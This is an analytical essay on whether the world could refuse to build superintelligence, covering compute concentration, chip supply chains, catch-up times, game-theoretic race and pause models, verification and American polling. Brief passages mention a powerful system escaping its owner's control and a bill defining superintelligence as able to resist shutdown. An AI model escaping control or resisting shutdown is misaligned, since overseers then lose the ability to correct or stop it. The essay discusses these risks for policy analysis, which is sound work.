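*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers five frontier AI companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, their computing power ranged from the equivalent of about 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips at SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million at OpenAI. All five companies are American, as is every model that has led Epoch AI's index of capabilities since 2023. The best Chinese models have trailed the leader over that period by seven months on average and never by less than four months.

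It is therefore reasonable to count five capable actors if we include only the leaders, or about ten if we add the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are some months behind. No government appears to train models at this level itself, though the American and Chinese governments could presumably take over companies that do.

These ten companies answer to two governments, which makes their decisions much less independent. It matters more that the governments act together when the companies are more eager to build. Suppose each government independently has a 30 per cent chance of stopping its own five companies. If each company is 90 per cent likely to abstain even when it isn't stopped, the chance that all ten abstain is 51 per cent, almost as high as under a joint treaty with a 30 per cent chance of stopping all ten. If each is only 50 per cent likely to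 abstain, the chance is 10 per cent with separate laws and 30 per cent with the treaty.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which could withdraw it if a government told them to. But these companies already have the computers, so they could become developers themselves.

### What it costs to compete

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Many companies could afford that, but a developer must first pay for many experiments to learn which run to do. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final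 training of released models.

Spending has risen steeply since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for computing in 2026. Some of that money goes to serving customers, but in 2025 roughly half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training. If that share is the same in 2026, OpenAI is spending about $25 billion a year to develop its models.

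Companies that follow the leaders spend far less. Denain and Wu report that in a recent year MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai $216 million. A follower can skip some experiments because it knows what has worked elsewhere. It is unclear how much of the difference this explains, since Z.ai devoted about the same share of its budget to experiments as OpenAI did.

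### Chips

A developer with money can buy computing power only if someone will sell the chips. TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on fast memory that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

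Although anyone who can build AI+ can end a refusal to build it, a newcomer who needs advanced chips depends on both TSMC and ASML, and either company could prevent the purchase. Both want to sell, so they would be unlikely to refuse on their own initiative. But the Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments could make them refuse, without having to find every laboratory that might want to build AI+.

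This barrier has two gaps. One is Huawei, which makes its own AI chips through a separate supply chain and accounted for about 6 per cent of the chips in 2025. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The other gap, smuggling, is larger for now. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there. That is slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time, though it was presumably spread among many buyers.

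Control over new chips would also not restrict the use of old ones. The main designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and anyone who already owned enough could keep using them. Chips do become less useful for the most advanced work as they age. For leading chips of recent generations, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. But this is because developers can buy better chips, and without new ones they would use the old ones for longer.

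### How quickly others catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, by Epoch AI's measure. The lag varies by skill. In October it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the programming and other work on which Anthropic built its revenue.

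The lag of about four months behind the five leaders comes from years in which they kept advancing and sold access to what they had made, so a refusal by all five could gain the world more time than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a company with a tenth of the computing power can stay close. It can invent better methods, though richer companies can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. It can copy methods that others have shown to work, as a small academic team did when it came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Or it can train on the output of a leading model, which probably helps the most and may reduce the computing power needed several times over. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude in this way.

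Copying and training on a rival's output both require someone to be ahead. If the leaders stopped short of AI+, their followers would probably reach the same point within a year, making ten capable actors instead of five. To go further, the followers would have to do the expensive exploration themselves with much less computing power. The earlier the leaders stopped, the harder this would be, but if they stopped one small step before AI+, the followers might have little left to discover.

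Publishing the weights of a system close to AI+ would undo much of this advantage, because nobody could recall the copies. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. By its figures, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level. Getting a copy of a system close to AI+ is much easier than training one, and its owner could use it to work on the remaining step.

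### How long a few actors are enough

AI achievements quickly become easier to repeat. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4 each month. GPT-4 had been the most advanced model available less than three years earlier.

To estimate roughly what this implies for a refusal, suppose that developing AI+ would at first cost $25 billion in computing, about what OpenAI may be spending on development in 2026. Once the cost had fallen a hundredfold, to $250 million, a company not much larger than Z.ai could afford it. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, so better chips alone would take nearly 17 years to cut the cost that much. Combined with better algorithms, they would take a little over three years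 at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress that Peter Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, and about one year at the highest.

If AI+ initially cost ten times as much, it would take about eight years longer if only chips improved, or 20 months longer if algorithms also improved at the slowest rate. A refusal to build it would slow algorithmic progress if it limited large experiments. So the period in which a handful of companies and two governments can decide whether to allow AI+ will probably last between three and twenty years, and nearer to three if research on algorithms continues freely.

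Other developments could shorten or lengthen it. Huawei or another manufacturer might learn to make advanced chips in quantity without TSMC and ASML, or a spy might steal the weights of a system close to AI+. But leading companies are also beginning to use their own AI systems to speed up their research. If this widened their lead, fewer organisations could build AI+ first, though those few would also get there sooner.

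Once dozens of companies can afford to build AI+, voluntary restraint will rarely be enough. With twenty developers, each would have to be 97 per cent likely to abstain for there to be an even chance that all of them did. Refusing to build AI+ would then depend on whether governments could keep chips, model weights and dangerous research from people who want to use them.

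## Whether racing rivals can stop

In a footnote to his remarks on active prevention, Chalmers describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created AI+ first. On this reasoning, Chinese AI+ would be far riskier for the US government than its own, though both would carry risks. Chalmers adds that an arms race might follow once people grasped the possible consequences. Responding to Chalmers, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute similarly argued that people might hold back to reduce the risk, but that the hope of overwhelming military advantage could lead states into even very dangerous research.

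The West Point answer assumes that the rival keeps building, so it doesn't show what the United States would do if China stopped. The same answer could come from a government that wanted both countries to stop or from one that would take advantage of Chinese restraint, but only the first would keep an agreement willingly.

### A worked example

Suppose that two developers, which could be companies or states, must each decide whether to build AI+ or abstain. If both abstain, each gets 0. A developer that builds alone and avoids catastrophe gets 10, while the one left behind gets −5. If both build and avoid catastrophe, each gets 4. A catastrophe costs both of them 100, whoever causes it. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if one builds and *q* the chance if both race, which will usually be higher because developers in a hurry take less care. The expected payoffs are then:

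- building alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*
- abstaining while the other builds: −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*
- building while the other builds: 4(1 − *q*) − 100*q*

| *p* and *q* | Build, if the other abstains | Build, if the other builds | Abstain, if the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 7.8 | −0.16 | −6.9 |
| 15% and 18% | −6.5 | −14.72 | −19.25 |
| 15% and 25% | −6.5 | −22 | −19.25 |

With risks of 2 and 4 per cent, each developer does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Both therefore build and get −0.16, although they would each have got 0 if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can rely much on the other's promise to abstain, because either could gain 7.8 by breaking it.

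With risks of 15 and 18 per cent, building alone is a bad idea, so a developer that expects the other to abstain will abstain too. But a developer that expects the other to build will also build, since −14.72 is better than −19.25. This is an assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, and the developers may end up in the worse one just because neither trusts the other.

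If racing raises the risk to 25 per cent, abstaining is better whether or not a rival races. Letting the rival go ahead alone is terrible, but joining in is worse, so the West Point argument fails.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows *p* or *q*, and the payoffs stand for whatever the developers care about, which may not be money.

### How beliefs decide the game

Building alone stops being worthwhile when *p* exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, the same threshold as for a builder with no rival. The loss from being left behind does not affect this threshold. So if both developers think *p* is above it, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, however much they fear losing.

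*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this point in general form. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at a risk of 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who thought an agreement would be feasible only if the risk were well above 50 per cent. That would be right only for someone who thought catastrophe was no worse than winning was good.

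There is also no dilemma when the risk is very low. In the example, if *q* is below about 4 per cent, both developers would rather race than have both abstain, so neither would want even a perfectly enforceable treaty.

Whether rivals race depends on what each believes about the danger and about the other's beliefs. Suppose the United States puts the risks at 15 and 18 per cent and China puts them at 2 and 4. China will build regardless, and the United States, knowing this, will build too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race. Even if both governments privately accept the higher figures, they may race if each thinks the other accepts the lower ones.

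The more a developer fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will abstain before it should abstain too. With risks of 15 and 18 per cent, a developer should abstain if it thinks there is at least a 41 per cent chance that the other will. If the loss from being left behind is 60 instead of 5, that threshold rises to 89 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. Such officials might still prefer that both sides stopped, but they would need much stronger evidence that the other side had.

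### Races that nobody can leave

Many discussions of AI races start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

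A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the safety level *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if this comes to more than 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, again up to a maximum of 1. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

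| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in all these cases. More teams usually increase it, but extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Under those conditions only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

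More surprisingly, information about a rival's progress does harm. A leader that knows its rival is close behind will give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team has less reason to go so far if it cannot tell how close the race is. This could be a problem for arms control, since inspectors who checked that a rival had stopped might also learn how close it was to AI+. In principle, though, an inspection could show whether a rival was complying without revealing how capable it was.

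Teams in this model cannot abstain from the race. A team that chooses *s* = 1 takes every precaution but still competes, and some team always wins. The model can therefore show how competition makes AI more dangerous, but not that competitors would refuse to stop.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that somebody will build it. In their model, written for the research organisation RAND, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

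(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in an assurance game if the cost is greater than the left-hand side. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the dividing line is a cost of 1.6. A government could therefore reduce the temptation to accelerate by sharing the benefits of AI, which narrows the gap between *A* and *B*. The temptation would also be smaller if haste did little to help a country win.

In another version, the countries choose repeatedly until the technology arrives, and each can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently. The threat works best if the technology is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As arrival becomes more likely, each country has less future benefit to lose, so the threat becomes much weaker.

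Cooperation in both of these models means building carefully. That might prevent a catastrophe, but it would not be a defeater in Chalmers's sense.

### Models in which states can pause

Aguirre, whose plan for limiting AI appeared earlier, co-wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins there is none. The key quantity, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

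Their formulas imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each should pause even if the other races. If the states are less certain of what it takes to build superintelligence, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is less sure of winning. Someone who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good should therefore pause in either case.

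Unequal states can reach what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Suppose the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice. On the original assumptions, the leader should pause once *C* passes about 1, whatever the laggard does. The laggard should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, since racing is its only real hope of winning. Between those values, the West Point worry is justified, although the leader would still rather pause.

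In this model, however, a state that pauses can still win, unlike one that gives up AI+ altogether. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. A state that pauses while an equally matched rival races keeps an 18 per cent chance of winning, which is why pausing alone can make sense. If one state gave up AI+ altogether, that would reduce the danger only if a lone developer were more careful than two in a race, which is the difference between *p* and *q* in the worked example.

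*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. Let *D* be the damage a nuclear war would do, *I* the cost of attacking, and π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

so a more destructive war requires a larger prize. In the AI race, by contrast, a player who waits is still exposed to the disaster that a rival may cause. Waiting gives no protection, and the size of the disaster makes no difference to the decision.

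The worked example gives the same result if *p* and *q* are equal. Against a rival who is certain to build, building is then better than abstaining by 9(1 − *p*), and the catastrophe's loss of 100 cancels out. But if the rival will abstain as long as the other side does, the full loss counts against building. The argument therefore helps explain why a race is hard to stop once both sides believe in it, but it gives them no reason to start one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), which presents another RAND model, finds that risks which accumulate during development could create conditions for cooperation.

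### Whether winning is worth it

All these models take the value of winning as given. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing undermines itself. Advocates of a race say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making an enemy's nuclear weapons useless. If so, as Aguirre also argues, rival states would have strong reasons to destroy the project. They might strike before it was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

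The leader could avoid this danger if it kept the project secret, or if rivals did not understand the technology or thought they could win. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project of this size would be very hard to hide, that the case for racing assumes rivals understand the technology, and that victory is uncertain if rivals expect to win.

They make a similar argument about control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. It would probably give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, which would also make it hardest to control. Even an obedient system might give a few officials or executives enough power to end democracy at home.

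This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage, but a weaker one to a government that expects superintelligence to be merely very useful. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments would go to war over something they still regard as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other to stop what looks like harmless research. But a government that does not take superintelligence seriously is also less likely to stop building it.

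Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should race first and slow down later. He argued that a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some months for safety work and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack nor catch up, and that the American government would use its lead for safety. China would also have to trust that the United States intended to stop, even while it was racing to get ahead.

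### Stopping a rival by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that major powers may soon deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It requires little trust between rivals. In Chalmers's terms, it is active prevention, with each state preventing the other.

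Sabotage could change a prisoner's dilemma by making it worse to build alone than to abstain. In the example with a 2 per cent risk, a lone builder expects 7.8. If its rival has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, and the builder loses 3 when stopped, the expected payoff falls to −0.84 and the builder should abstain.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard deterrence as promising but limited. They think it might delay the most advanced systems, but find it implausible that it would halt progress permanently. It also risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would be dangerously unstable. Each state would also need to know when its rival's project was becoming dangerous, so deterrence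 requires much of the same information as a treaty.

### What each side would have to see

How good the information must be depends on the game. In the assurance game with risks of 15 and 18 per cent, a developer needs only 41 per cent confidence that the other is abstaining to have reason to abstain too. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that verification could be far from perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other side gets 0. Their table fits their definition of the game only if read this way. On these figures, 11 per cent confidence would be enough.

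Stopping is much harder in a prisoner's dilemma. With risks of 2 and 4 per cent, if catching a cheat early led the rival to start building too, both would get −0.16. A rival would still benefit from cheating unless the chance of being caught were at least 98 per cent. If sanctions also lowered a caught cheat's payoff by 10, a 43 per cent chance would be enough to deter cheating. So rivals who both fear AI+ mainly need to reassure each other, while rivals who are less afraid also need a way to punish cheating.

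Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly, because discovering one after someone has built AI+ would be of little use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines agreements enforced by devices inside AI chips, and measures detection by the chance that the first side to cheat would still win. If a state values keeping the agreement at 1, winning at 1.5 and losing at 0, and there is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating makes sense only with at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Winning would be worth only about 1 to a state that was mostly indifferent to further gains, but between 2 and 10 to one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount. The paper treats values up to 1.5 as a reasonable compromise. A state that valued winning at 5 would need only a 22 per cent chance of winning to justify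 cheating.

To trust a promise not to build AI+, each government would have to know where the other's large stocks of AI chips were and what people were using them for, and have some assurance that no stocks were hidden. Smugglers have already brought chips into China, which suggests that an official declaration might leave out a lot. Each government would also need to know whether researchers were finding ways to build AI+ with far fewer chips, which it could not learn by counting data centres.

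States have often refused such openness. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. The conflict is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, or when the technology is used throughout an economy and its armed forces.

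AI in general has both problems. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would have neither, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. States could reduce the exposure of secrets by keeping military AI out of the data centres that inspectors visit. The argument would be more convincing if superintelligence came from a separate government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. At present the most likely builders are companies that sell each new model and train the next one in the same kind of data centre that serves their customers. An inspector might see every chip in the building and still not know whether the work would lead to AI+.

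Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, verification could support an agreement for some years, but not for the centuries needed to defeat Chalmers's forecast.

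### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

American officials mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma or would rather race in any case. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". He dismissed the fears as a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Someone who believes this will put *p* close to zero and see little reason to abstain even if China did.

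Other American statements fit an assurance game equally well. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Like the West Point answer, this is an objection to stopping alone. Johnson might also oppose a joint halt, but his argument does not commit him to opposing one.

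David Sacks, who formerly led the administration's AI policy, told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough. This would be good advice if the risks were 15 and 25 per cent, because a developer should then abstain whatever its rivals do. If the risks were 15 and 18 per cent, a developer could sincerely want everyone to stop and still be unwilling to stop first.

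In China the calls for a slowdown met with suspicion. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said the American companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for others. In Qi's article, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua said the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so these comments are better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what its leaders privately believe.

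When he proposed a slowdown, Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and argued that democracies must keep their lead. He may sincerely fear both uncontrolled AI and Chinese power. But a company that cared only about staying ahead could have proposed the same measures, so China can learn little from the proposal about the motive behind it.

It is uncertain whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the idea of this race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba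 announced a plan in 2025 to work towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. A Chinese company can pursue superintelligence without its government having decided to race, but American officials may not see the difference. If the United States speeds up in response, China may feel compelled to race as well.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have been taking the danger more seriously since 2023. Their evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and a Biden administration executive order that required developers to share safety test results. But Trump revoked the order soon after taking office in 2025. A government's view of the danger can therefore change with an election, and a state considering a long agreement would have to trust future governments.

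The two governments do share some fears. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, said ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for September that neither country wanted terrorists or criminals to use AI against financial systems or critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). An agreement on such misuse would be easier to reach because it would not require either country to give up AI+. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of the most advanced models, but that any agreement was "a long way" off. The two sides had not yet agreed on which models to test or how to test them.

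## What the public says it wants

Neither the American nor the Chinese government shows much sign of wanting to stop, but American governments are elected, and most American voters are uneasy about AI. If their unease amounts to reluctance to see AI+ built, the public has taken the first of the four steps towards a lasting refusal. Polls can help settle whether it does, but most poll questions are about something else.

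Headlines about these polls conflate four attitudes: worrying about AI, wanting companies to develop it more slowly, wanting governments to regulate it, and wanting nobody to build superintelligence at all. Only the last is disinclination in Chalmers's sense. Someone can hold any of the other three and still want superintelligence.

### Worry, speed and regulation

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The headline figure was the total, 73 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", so the total is weak evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is.

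People answer more cautiously when asked about likelihood. In an online survey of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September, 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

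In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Refusing to build AI+ would only partly address the larger group's concern, since people can already misuse existing systems.

The polls largely agree on speed. When the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked American adults about the pace of AI development, 64 per cent said it was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October. CBS News had reached a similar conclusion on 18 September in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), whose headline adds that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

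Regulation is even more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9 per cent were opposed. Such standards might eventually block AI+ if no developer could meet them, but they might also make people comfortable with building it.

### Whether anyone should build superintelligence

Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Even the stricter answer is a pause, because a satisfactory evaluation would end it.

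The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published a poll in October 2025 that asked directly about superintelligence. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. It first defined "Superhuman AI" for them as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks and can design even better AI systems. In Chalmers's terms, this is at least AI+ and could lead to AI++.

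Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop advanced AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it only once developers had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Sixteen per cent favoured developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16 per cent fell in between.

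*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's own summary, adds the first two groups together to get 64 per cent, but the groups want different things. More than half of the 64 per cent would accept superintelligence if it were convincingly proved safe, and a refusal that depended on them would then only have delayed it. If no such proof came, they would have reason to keep refusing. The share of Americans who would support a very long refusal could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 64 per cent, depending on what safety research achieves.

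People were less opposed to "Expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Only 17 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it. This is some evidence that people distinguish between levels of AI and don't just dislike AI in general.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence seems to have much broader support. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and 68 per cent supported it while 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans. An account of the survey in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, mentions no outside client, so the firm may have run the poll on its own initiative.

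The bill combines a temporary measure with a permanent one, and voters had to accept or reject both. It also defines superintelligent programs as capable of resisting human attempts to shut them down, a property that hardly anyone wants. The 68 per cent probably includes many people who, like the 34 per cent in the earlier poll, would accept superintelligence if it were safe, but they had no way to say so in this poll.

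Opinion was less settled before the present boom. In a study of American attitudes for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Zhang (2019) found "mixed support" for developing high-level machine intelligence, even though Americans expected it to do more harm than good. They put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 54 per cent.

### How the question changes the answer

The clearest evidence on the effect of wording comes from one poll that asked the same people about a ban in several ways. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It compared three policies in pairs: no regulation, mandatory safety standards, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

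Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21, so at most 21 per cent can have ranked the ban first. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78 to 8. Voting theorists call a policy that wins every pairing a Condorcet winner, and it is usually the best guide to what a group would settle on.

In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. This sounds much like the ban that only 21 per cent preferred to standards. At least 48 per cent of the sample must have both agreed with the statement and chosen standards over the ban. Their answers may have been consistent, since a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would start sooner than a ban on AI smarter than humans. Many may also have seen the requirement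 to demonstrate control as another safety standard.

Put side by side, the questions produce almost any level of support for stopping:

| Poll | What respondents could choose or rate | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban until systems are proved safe, or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |
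| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never developing superhuman AI, among several options | 30% |
| Public First, September 2026 | A pause because AI is "good enough", or continued development | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban until systems are proved safe, or no regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proved, rated separately | 64% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill, for or against | 68% |
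| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it, agree or disagree | 82% |

The lower figures come from questions that include an attractive middle option, such as slowing down or setting standards. Public First offered only a pause or continued development, and 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac, polling about two weeks apart from Public First, also offered a slowdown, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop. The polls differed in other ways too, but many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably be content with a slowdown.

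The higher figures come mostly from questions that let people approve of one proposal without giving up another, and some respondents evidently approve of any proposal they are asked about. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent supported both. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development had the most support, but 52 per cent also supported unrestricted development.

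According to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), an Axios Harris poll found that 77 per cent wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The slogan-like wording may have inflated that figure, since few people would say they wanted companies to rush and get it wrong.

In politics, the alternatives are rarely fixed. If legislators had to choose between banning AI and leaving it alone, the public would probably back the ban. But companies that wanted to prevent a ban could offer modest standards instead, and much of the support for the ban would shift to the standards.

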